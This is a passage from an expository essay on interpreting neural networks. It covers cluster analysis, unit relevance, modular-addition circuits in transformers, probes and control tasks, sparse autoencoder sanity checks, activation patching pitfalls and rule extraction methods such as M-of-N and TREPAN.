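The trees became misleading for individual words. "Give", which has a short vowel, appeared beside "gibe", and "pint", which has a long one, appeared beside "tint". The network pronounced every exception correctly, but someone with only the diagram would conclude that it had learned that a final "e" lengthens the vowel and had missed the exceptions. Plotting the first two principal components also put many exceptions in the wrong group, which isn't surprising because even the first three components accounted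 for only about 24% of the variance.

Clustering treats all directions in the hidden space alike, but the output units respond only to the directions picked out by their weights. So Bullinaria plotted each word by the total input it sent to the output units for the long and the short "i". The two groups now separated cleanly, with "pint", "hive" and "wind" close to the border. The plot also showed why the network began to pronounce exceptions as if they were regular, as people with a reading disorder called surface dyslexia do, when he damaged it by shrinking all its weights. The points drifted in roughly the same direction, so the words near the border crossed first. The method is easy to apply only because this network had one hidden layer and a separate output unit for each sound.

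How much such diagrams matter depends on what researchers want from them. In *What connectionist models learn*, a 1990 target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Hanson and Burr analysed several large networks. They argued that connectionism was distinctive because researchers could use networks to study how learning and representation affect each other, not because it used distributed representations or lacked explicit rules. A diagram that misplaces "give" is a serious problem for their programme because it misrepresents what the network learned. Clusters are also a serious problem for it because they can appear in untrained networks.

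### Removing a unit to see what it did

In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky wanted to know what each unit contributed to a network's performance. The size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor guide, because large weights may cancel each other out further on or feed units that are already fully on. They therefore defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus the error with it, so a useful unit, whose removal makes the error rise, has high relevance.

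Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit. To avoid that, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a dial α on each unit that multiplies its output. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it is gone, so

relevance = E(α = 0) − E(α = 1),

where E is the error. They then estimated the difference from the slope of the error at α = 1:

relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α.

Backpropagation can calculate this slope for all the units together, much as it calculates the changes to the weights, so nobody has to turn the dial.

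The estimate assumes that the error changes in a straight line as α goes from 1 to 0, which it usually doesn't. Suppose a sigmoid output unit has a target of 1 and receives an input of 3, all from one hidden unit. Its output is 0.95. Without the hidden unit, the input would be 0 and the output 0.5, so the error would rise from 0.05 to 0.5 and the true relevance is 0.45. The slope gives only 0.14, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at an input of 3. With squared error, the usual measure in training, the estimate is even worse, at 0.01 when the true relevance is 0.25. The slope of a squared error shrinks along with the error itself, so a unit that keeps the error small appears to have almost no relevance. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with squared error but measured relevance with the plain difference between output and target.

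In one test, a network had four inputs, and the first was enough to give the right answer every time. The second and third were only partly correlated with the answer, at 0.6 and 0.2, and the fourth was not correlated with it at all. The weights from the inputs followed these correlations, averaging 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 over 100 runs. But the relevance estimates, which measured how much the network's performance depended on each input, were 0.46 for the first and close to zero for the other three.

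Another network had to switch on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs were off (the exception). After training, one hidden unit handled the rule and another handled the exception. The rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17, so removing the less relevant unit would leave a network that follows the rule and gets 15 of the 16 cases right. When relevance was calculated from squared error, the exception unit wrongly ranked higher (0.033, against 0.029 for the rule unit).

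Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by seven features. Two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. The researchers repeatedly removed the least relevant feature and retrained the network until two were left. All 100 runs ended with one of the two correct pairs, whereas random removal would leave a correct pair in 9.5% of runs.

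This is a good way to find a simple rule for the task, but it reveals less about the original network. Before trimming, that network used nearly all seven features, since six of them were partly correlated with the answer. Retraining after each cut then changed how it used the remaining features, so the two-feature rule describes only the final network.

Redundancy can also make units look irrelevant. If two units do the same job, removing either one changes little, even though the network needs one of them. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised by how often a network still met their standard after they removed a hidden unit without retraining. Bullinaria describes a simple model in which, once there were more than about 150 hidden units, no single unit contributed enough for its removal to reverse an output.

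### How a network adds on a clock

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues went beyond labelling units and wrote out the procedure a small transformer had learned for adding numbers modulo 113. Modular addition is ordinary addition except that the numbers wrap round, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It represented a number a by the cosine and sine of wa, where w is a fixed angle per step, in effect placing the number on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do with the standard identities

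cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A single circle would be enough in principle, but with 113 numbers on it, the runner-up scores 0.998, only slightly less than the correct answer. The network instead used five circles with different values of w and added up the scores. Two answers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. Nanda and colleagues found these periodic patterns in the weights and activations, and tested their account by ablation. The network's performance suffered only when they removed frequencies it relied on.

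*The Clock and the Pizza*, a paper that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues published the same year, showed that networks can also do this another way. They called the procedure described above the "clock". Some of their networks instead appeared to take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, which requires only an average. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock. Both sums come to 2, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so if the circle is divided like a pizza, the network can identify the answer by the pair of opposite slices that contains the midpoint.

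Unlike the clock method, the pizza method fails for two numbers that lie opposite each other on the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 9 and 3, although the first pair sums to 2 and the second to 0. More generally, the strength of the signal is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. A pizza network therefore needs other circles to handle the pairs that are opposite each other on one circle. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the designs apart, since a clock network's scores should not depend on a − b. They found that changing how much a network could use attention switched it between the two designs, and that some networks used several methods side by side.

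In a 2025 paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that both designs carry out the same more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says, for instance, that a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 2 and 1, the number must be 5. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a few candidates, and together the circles leave only one. McCracken and colleagues reported this pattern in transformers and in simpler layered networks, including ones with several hidden layers.

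Their argument resembles Sejnowski and Rosenberg's conclusion from three versions of NETtalk, that networks with different parts can be alike at a higher level of description. But the clock and pizza formulas still differ for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, so predicting where a particular network will be least certain requires the more detailed account.

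## Does a pattern found inside a network show that the network uses it?

When a researcher names a hidden unit or a cluster after a property, the name can stand for three claims. The weakest is that the property is decodable, meaning that someone can work it out from the activations. A stronger claim is that training put the property there. The claim that matters most for explaining behaviour is that the network uses the property to produce its output.

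A property can be decodable from a network without any training. For example, a threshold unit with inputs x and y might have randomly chosen weights of 0.7 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5. The unit comes on exactly when x is on, so anyone can read x from it, although it has learned nothing. Training can also create a sensitivity that makes little difference to the output, as it did for the partly correlated inputs in Mozer and Smolensky's test. And a trained output layer can use a pattern that was there before training.

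### Clusters in networks that nobody had trained

By the early 1990s, researchers routinely clustered the hidden states of recurrent networks and interpreted the clusters as categories the networks had learned. Kolen (1994) argued in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* that such clusters often appear without any learning.

Kolen's test case was the Reber grammar, a small machine with five states that psychologists had used to study how people pick up rules without noticing. The machine prints strings of letters as it moves between states. David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland had trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next letter, and they credited the clusters in its hidden states to this training. Kolen built an untrained network of the same kind, with two state units and random weights, and ran the grammar's strings of up to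 eight letters through it. Its states fell into clear groups, and the strings in each group ended in the same two letters. In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the machine's state, so the untrained network's clusters matched the grammar's states.

A network with one state unit and two input letters shows why. The unit's state, s, lies between 0 and 1. The letter A changes s to 0.3s, and B changes it to 0.3s + 0.7.

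| Last two letters | Possible states |
|---|---|
| A, then A | 0 to 0.09 |
| B, then A | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| A, then B | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| B, then B | 0.91 to 1 |

Each letter squeezes the whole range of states into a narrower one, so the latest letter determines the broad region the state falls in, and the letter before it determines a smaller region inside. Kolen took the mathematics from the theory of iterated function systems, which also explains fractals such as the Sierpinski triangle. He argued that random weights normally squeeze a recurrent network's states in this way. The clusters appeared again when he repeated the demonstration with another type of recurrent network, in which each letter had its own set of weights.

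Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had published a cluster diagram of an untrained network in 1988, and it already showed groups based on the latest letter. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about training recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training". He thought that training mainly adjusted how the output layer used the states, and that much of the training time passed before the small starting weights had changed enough for the regions to separate.

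A network could still use the untrained clusters to predict the next letter, even though training had not created them. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* that when the starting weights are small, the clusters correspond to Markov prediction contexts, which group histories that share their most recent symbols. They extracted working predictive models from these clusters.

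Kolen's argument is strongest for tasks that need only a short memory. In the two-letter example, changing the letter ten places before the latest one moves the state by about four millionths. Such squeezing does not easily explain Elman's finding that one component of the hidden state separated singular from plural subjects, because his network had to keep that difference across several words.

### Patterns that were already in the data

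Kolen allowed that cluster analysis might be valid for networks without recurrent connections, such as NETtalk. Verschure (1992) criticized NETtalk on different grounds, arguing in *Taking Connectionism Seriously* that the sound features its designers had chosen for the output units already separated vowels from consonants.

Verschure counted how often each feature occurred in the codes for the sounds. "Tensed" occurred nine times for vowels and never for consonants, while "voiced" occurred 21 times for consonants and once for a vowel. The features used to code about 95% of the vowels coded only about 5% of the consonants, and the reverse was also true. He called the result circular. The designers described the task in symbols and turned the symbols into patterns of activity. The network grouped the patterns by similarity, and the designers then interpreted the groups as symbols that had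 emerged from the network.

Verschure's argument is a good objection to the claim that the network discovered the distinction between vowels and consonants without help. But the network still had to learn which letters went with which sounds. Each letter had its own input unit, so the code for "a" was no closer to the code for "e" than to the code for "t". The output units also could not have produced such different features for vowels and consonants unless the hidden states differed too. NETtalk therefore learned the distinction and used it.

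Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, extended this line of criticism to Elman's clusters of nouns and verbs. He drew on work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, who counted how often common words appeared in nearby positions before and after one another in a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups. They then clustered words with similar counts, without using a neural network, and the groups closely resembled Elman's and were sometimes better. Thornton concluded that analyses such as Elman's mainly describe the text a network was trained on.

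Finch and Chater concluded more mildly that the network had picked up these statistics. That seems fairer, since Elman's network had no other source for its categories. But two methods can find the same groups in similar data without the network's predictions depending on those groups. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to look at what happens to the hidden activity later in the network.

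### Bar detectors in a network that measures curvature

Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out how a surface curves from the way light falls on it. Some of its hidden units came to resemble the cells in the visual cortex that physiologists describe as detectors of bars or edges. An observer who recorded only what excited these units would have called them bar detectors, although their function was to help compute curvature.

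Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a unit's function depends on both its receptive field (the inputs that excite it) and its projective field (the units it acts on).

The first exclusive-or network is a small example of the same point. Its hidden unit h1 is on when at least one input is on, and h2 is on when both are. The output rule, [h1 − h2 > 0.5], uses h2 to keep the answer at 0 when both inputs are on. If the rule is [h1 + h2 > 1.5], the network computes "and", and h2 has to be on for the answer to be 1. If the rule is [h1 > 0.5], the network computes "or" and h2 has no effect. In all three networks, h2 responds to the same inputs and "both inputs are on" can be decoded from it, so only its connection to the output shows whether and how the network uses it.

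### Probes and random labels

Researchers who study large language models cannot draw every unit's connections, so they often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that probing grew popular after 2017, when transformers began to outperform earlier models and nobody knew why.

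A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded, but the probe may have learned much of the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang checked for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7. They trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model cannot have learned anything about them, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

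Suppose a large probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a small probe gets 93% and 60%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, against 33 for the small one. The small probe's result is better evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech, because the small probe is less able to memorise.

Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the property. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare the problem to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Mueller and colleagues write that probing studies lacked consistent baselines and that researchers often did not check their claims by intervening in the model.

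The difference matters in practice. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The reason might be that it has represented the request as toxic, or that the request mentions a demographic group that often appears in toxic text. A probe may find both properties in the activations. If the model relies on the mention of the group, it is more likely to make mistakes on new requests.

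### Readable features from random transformers

Kolen's test has a close modern counterpart. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how easily people or other models can describe its features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked what happens to this measure when the underlying model has never been trained.

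They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each trained model, they also prepared versions with random weights. In some, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and in one of these they kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Another version was the model just before training. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before.

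Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and sampled 100 features from each. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then tried to use it to distinguish passages where the marked words activated the feature from passages where they did not. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models did worse than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

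One possible explanation is that the structure was already in the text. Most words are rare, so a record of which word is present is sparse before any network processes it. Suppose an activation x is a combination of a few features,

x = Dz + noise,

where z lists the strengths of the features, most of them zero, and each column of the matrix D gives the direction of one feature. If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W of random weights, the result is

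Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths in z have stayed the same, and a sparse autoencoder can look for the new directions as easily as for the old ones. Transformers also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random networks can make their inputs look even sparser, but did not settle which effect explains their results.

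In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. Features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, and did not become more complex in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore criticize the score, because a feature can score highly even if it means little more than "this word is present". They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. They also mention earlier studies in which trained and random networks differed clearly, including one on models trained on chess games. They suggest that language may be unusual because its sparse structure already lines up with meaning.

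Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, turned the experiment round. They kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the directions of the features at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature comes on. In a milder version, they let the directions move during training but kept them close to their random starting points. Their baselines came near to fully trained autoencoders on the usual tests:

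| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ease of description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The milder version is less random than it sounds, because training could still have put a good deal into these dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (identical directions have a similarity of 1). An arrow of length 1 that meets this limit can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to where it started, and training can determine where that component points.

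Their test on artificial data avoids this difficulty. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well with a dictionary that is mostly wrong.

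One of the four scores, causal editing, measures whether researchers can change one thing in a model's output by changing selected features. The baseline with random parts scored slightly better on it than the trained autoencoder. So even a successful intervention does not show that researchers have found the features into which the model itself divides its activity.

### Activation patching, step by step

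Activation patching is the standard way to test whether a network uses a part of its internal activity. The researcher runs the network on one input and records the output. Next, the researcher runs it on a different input and saves the value of the unit in question. Finally, the researcher runs the first input again but replaces the unit's value with the saved one, and lets the rest of the network continue from there. If m is some measure of the output and z is the unit, then

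indirect effect = m(with the unit's own value of z) − m(with the replacement value of z).

Mueller and colleagues give this as the general formula. The replacement value can come from an input with the opposite answer or be the unit's average over many inputs. It can also be zero, which makes the procedure an ablation.

The choice matters even in the first exclusive-or network. On the input 01, h1 is on, h2 is off and the output is 1. The table shows the output on 01 when one hidden value is copied from another input.

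| Source of the copied value | Copy h1 only | Copy h2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Input 00 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 11 | 1 | 0 |

With 00 as the source, h1 has an effect of 1 and h2 has none. With 11 as the source, the effects are reversed. Both results are correct, because h1 makes the network's output for 01 differ from its output for 00, and h2 makes it differ from its output for 11. Someone who tried only one source would wrongly conclude that one of the units was idle.

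### When a patch opens a path the network does not use

Most features of interest in a language model are directions across many units, so researchers often patch a direction and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that this can give misleading results.

This happens in the following small network. Hidden units a and b both copy the input, and a third unit, c, is always 0. The output is a + 2c, so b has no influence on it, and all the information the network uses is in a. Suppose a researcher patches the average of b and c, which is a direction across those two units. The average is 0.5 on the input 1 and 1.5 on the input 3, so to patch from 3 into 1, the researcher raises both b and c by 1.

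| Run | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Input 1, after the patch | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The patch changes the output to exactly what the input 3 would have produced, even though the network doesn't use the average of b and c to carry its input to the output. In normal runs, b varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and c is connected to the output but never varies. The patch takes information from b and uses it to change c, which changes the output. Patching b or c alone has no effect. One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output and see whether patching along the rest still works.

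In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some explanations that everyone would accept also met it. They attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply makes it hard to treat the check as conclusive, since information spread over several units can be real even if no single part of it works alone. But the three-unit network shows that the problem is possible in principle, so a successful patch along a direction needs further evidence that the route is active in normal use.

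### One network, several explanations

Even if every patch works as intended, more than one explanation may fit. Imagine a network with four hidden units, two from the first exclusive-or network, which count the active inputs, and two from the second, which compare the inputs. Let g1 and g2 stand for the comparing units. The output is

[h1 − h2 + g1 + g2 > 0.5].

On each of the four original inputs, the counting pair and the comparing pair each contribute the correct answer, 1 or 0. If a researcher silences either pair, the other gives all four correct answers on its own. Two researchers who silenced different pairs could each claim to have found a complete circuit, the term for a part of a network that performs a task, and their circuits would share no hidden units.

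In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied trained networks small enough to search exhaustively and found several incompatible circuits that reproduced the behaviour of a single network. The same circuit could also support more than one interpretation. Doubts about identifiability therefore apply to circuits as well as to the features of sparse autoencoders.

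Denis Sutter and colleagues reached a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers usually map the algorithm's steps to the network's activations, then check whether changing the activation for a step changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can pass such a test if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be.

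The reason is similar to the problem with large probes. As long as the activations distinguish the inputs, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and produce an activation that leads to the required output. The mapping then does the computation that the researcher credits to the network. Simple mappings, such as linear ones, leave less room for this. But a researcher who allows only linear mappings assumes that the network stores its features as directions, which is part of what needs testing.

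### Standards for testing a claim

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for claims about the inside of networks to be falsifiable and reproducible, and propose a common framework for evaluating such claims. Heap and colleagues want comparisons with random models to become routine. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders as a minimum check for new designs.

| Method | Claim it can support | How it can mislead |
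|---|---|---|
| Clustering or principal components | The property is decodable | The pattern may come from the data or from random weights |
| Probe with a control task | The property is decodable without much memorising by the probe | The network may ignore the property |
| Same analysis on an untrained network | Training put the property there, if the untrained network lacks it | A poor score may miss real differences |
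| Ablating or patching a unit | The network uses the unit on the inputs tested | Another unit may do the same job and hide the effect |
| Patching a direction or a mapped variable | The network uses the property, if the route is active in normal runs | The patch or the mapping may do the work |

A claim about a network is easier to falsify if it predicts what happens on inputs that weren't used to find it. In the four-unit network, the two circuits agree on the original inputs but not on all others. The comparing circuit predicts 0 when both inputs are 0.3, and the counting circuit predicts 0 when the inputs are 1.2 and 0.5. The whole network gives 1 in both cases, so neither circuit is a full explanation.

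## Can what a network has learned be written out as rules?

Michie and Michalski had asked for learning programs that express their results in symbols. In the 1990s engineers tried to meet this demand while still using neural networks. In their method, rule extraction, they trained a network as usual, then derived explicit rules, a decision tree or an automaton that reproduced its behaviour. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's comment on his last theorem, in which he claimed a wonderful discovery but did not say what it was.

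Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published the standard classification of rule-extraction methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). It groups methods mainly by how much of the network's internal structure they use. Decompositional methods write rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two approaches. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues noted in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most of the early work concerned feedforward networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops.

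*Understanding the data*, an overview of the field, lists four measures of an extracted rule set's quality:

- Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer on new cases.
- Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network, right or wrong.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow them. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each.
- Consistency is whether networks from different training runs yield rules that classify new cases alike.

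Making rules more accurate can lower their fidelity, so that they describe the network less well. Suppose a network is right on 90 cases out of 100. Rules that copy it exactly have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Rules that are right every time have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of at most 90%.

### From one unit to a list of rules

The simplest decompositional technique is the subset method. Take a threshold unit with binary inputs a, b, c and d, weights of 2, 2, 2 and −4, and a threshold of 3. It comes on when

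2a + 2b + 2c − 4d > 3.

The method looks for sets of inputs that guarantee this, beginning with the positive weights. A single input contributes 2, which is too little. Any two contribute 4, which is enough. All three contribute 6, but this set adds nothing new because it contains a pair that already suffices. The method then checks the negative weight. Input d takes away 4, which switches the unit off even when a, b and c are all on. Every rule therefore needs the condition "not d":

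- If a and b and not d, the unit is on.
- If a and c and not d, the unit is on.
- If b and c and not d, the unit is on.

The M-of-N form, which requires at least M of N listed conditions, combines these rules into one: at least two of a, b and c must be true, and d must be false. If the weight on d were −2, the other three inputs together would outweigh it. The subset method would then return four rules, and the M-of-N form would be "at least three of a, b, c and not-d".

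Writing out a unit's rules becomes difficult when it has many inputs, because n inputs have 2^n subsets. That is 16 for four inputs, about a million for 20, and more than 10^68 for the 228 inputs of one of Towell and Shavlik's networks. A more efficient search would not solve the whole problem, since the list of rules can itself be enormous. "At least 10 of 20" expands into 184,756 rules, none of them redundant. In 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano limited their rules to four conditions each and, as Towell and Shavlik report, still extracted more than 400 for one of a network's 23 outputs.

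### Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik made the problem easier by starting from a network that already had some meaning. Their program, KBANN, took rules from biology textbooks and papers and built a network with a unit for each conclusion. It gave large weights to the links that the rules called for and added weak links elsewhere, so that training could correct the rules. Many hidden units therefore had names before training began. To get rules back out, the M-of-N method goes through six steps:

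1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging groups until none are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete groups that cannot affect whether the unit comes on, or that never matter on a training example.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
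6. Simplify the rule to M-of-N form where possible.

In one of their examples, a unit has three links with weights of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1, and the method reduces it to "two of three". Two strong links contribute 12.2, while one strong link and all four weak ones contribute only 10.5. If the threshold lies between these values, the weak links never affect whether the unit reaches it, so the method can delete them.

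They tested the method on two problems about DNA. In the first, the network had to recognise promoters, short sequences at which a cell starts to read a gene, from 53 examples and 53 counterexamples. The original rules were too strict to recognise any of the promoters. In the second, the network had to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a sequence that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, from 1,000 examples.

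A subset method, run for comparison with a cap on the number of rules, still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, whereas the M-of-N method summarised a promoter network of 3,000 links in nine rules. On training examples, the M-of-N rules matched the network's answer 93% of the time for splice junctions and 98 or 99% of the time for promoters (the published figures differ slightly). The subset rules matched it about 87% of the time for both.

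The nine rules left out the original rules about the twist of the DNA molecule, which suggested that those rules mattered less than biologists had thought. But several of the nine were hard to understand, and Towell and Shavlik themselves called the rules "somewhat murky". One rule requires that 4 times the number of matches with one pattern, plus 1.5 times the matches with a second, minus 1.5 times the matches with a third, exceed 10.

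On new promoter examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than rules from methods that used no network. On splice junctions they were slightly more accurate than the networks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik attributed such gains to the third step, which deletes weak links that had fitted chance patterns in the training data.

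This explanation fits their results on the MONKS problems, artificial tasks about figures with six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, the extracted M-of-N rules became perfect with less training data than the network needed. The network had learned its training examples, but the combined effect of its weak links made it misclassify some unseen figures. The rules left those links out, which made them better classifiers but less useful for predicting the network's behaviour, because they omitted the cause of its mistakes.

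The fidelity figures show the same pattern. When a network misclassified a promoter example from its training data, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer only 10% of the time. That figure comes from few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on their training data.

The method also assumes that each unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training doesn't change what a unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that if a network lacks a suitable unit for some concept, training will alter existing units to represent it, making their inherited labels misleading. They hadn't shown that the method worked on an ordinary network that starts from random weights.

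### TREPAN and the use of queries

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), avoided these requirements with TREPAN, a pedagogical method that doesn't use the network's weights. It sends inputs to the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that predicts them.

An ordinary tree-growing program has less data to work with at lower branches, because each split divides the training examples further. TREPAN can generate new inputs and get the network's output for each. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. If a branch applies only to patients over 60 with high blood pressure, for example, TREPAN generates examples of such patients, drawing their other features at random from the range in the training data. Each split is a test on one feature or an M-of-N test on several.

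TREPAN decides where to grow the tree next by giving each unfinished branch the score

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Growth stops when nearly all the inputs at every branch get the same answer from the network, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

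The experiments used records of 303 heart patients, 468 DNA sequences for recognising promoters, 20,000 DNA sequences for recognising protein-coding regions, and the votes of 435 members of Congress, from which the tree predicted each member's party. C4.5 is a standard program that grows a tree directly from the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes: TREPAN, C4.5 |
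|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8, 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2, 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0, 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2, 20.1 |

All the accuracy and fidelity figures come from cases outside the training data. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were one to three percentage points less accurate than the networks. Training a network can therefore be useful even for someone who only wants a tree.

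The table can also be used to estimate roughly how many of the networks' mistakes the trees reproduced. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of them was right each time they disagreed. Because the tree was 3 points less accurate overall, the network alone must have been right on 8.65% of all cases and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the tree failed to reproduce about 60% of its mistakes. For heart disease, the same calculation gives about 10%. A doctor could therefore learn a good deal about where the network goes wrong from the heart-disease tree, but a biologist using the promoter tree would miss most of that network's errors.

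TREPAN generates random inputs by drawing each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a patient whose symptoms contradict each other. Some splits may then describe how the network responds to such inputs.

### Exact rules and readable rules

Many networks can be converted into rules that reproduce them exactly, but the result can be very large. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts networks of rectified linear units into equivalent decision trees and examines the trade-off between fidelity and transparency. A rectified linear unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, in which case the unit is "on", and 0 otherwise. Once it is known which hidden units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test each hidden unit and end each branch with the right sum. Ten hidden units allow up to 1,024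 combinations of on and off, and 30 allow more than a billion. Some combinations never occur, but the remaining tests still involve weighted sums of many inputs, which are about as hard to read as the original weights.

A shorter description has to leave something out, and what it leaves out depends on the choices of the person extracting it. In TREPAN, for example, the user can limit the tree to 15 nodes, but nobody can tell from that tree alone whether the missing branches contain harmless detail or the network's worst errors. Rules with 95% fidelity may be slightly wrong everywhere or completely wrong on one small group of patients.

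One can prove individual rules without writing out the whole network. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun did this with validity interval analysis, which tracks the range of values that each unit can take. For the unit with weights 2, 2, 2 and −4, the rule "if a and b and not d" fixes three inputs and leaves c free. The sum then lies between 4 and 6, which is always above 3, so the rule holds for every value of c. Testing a sample of inputs cannot give this guarantee. In larger networks, though, the ranges can become too wide to settle whether a rule holds.

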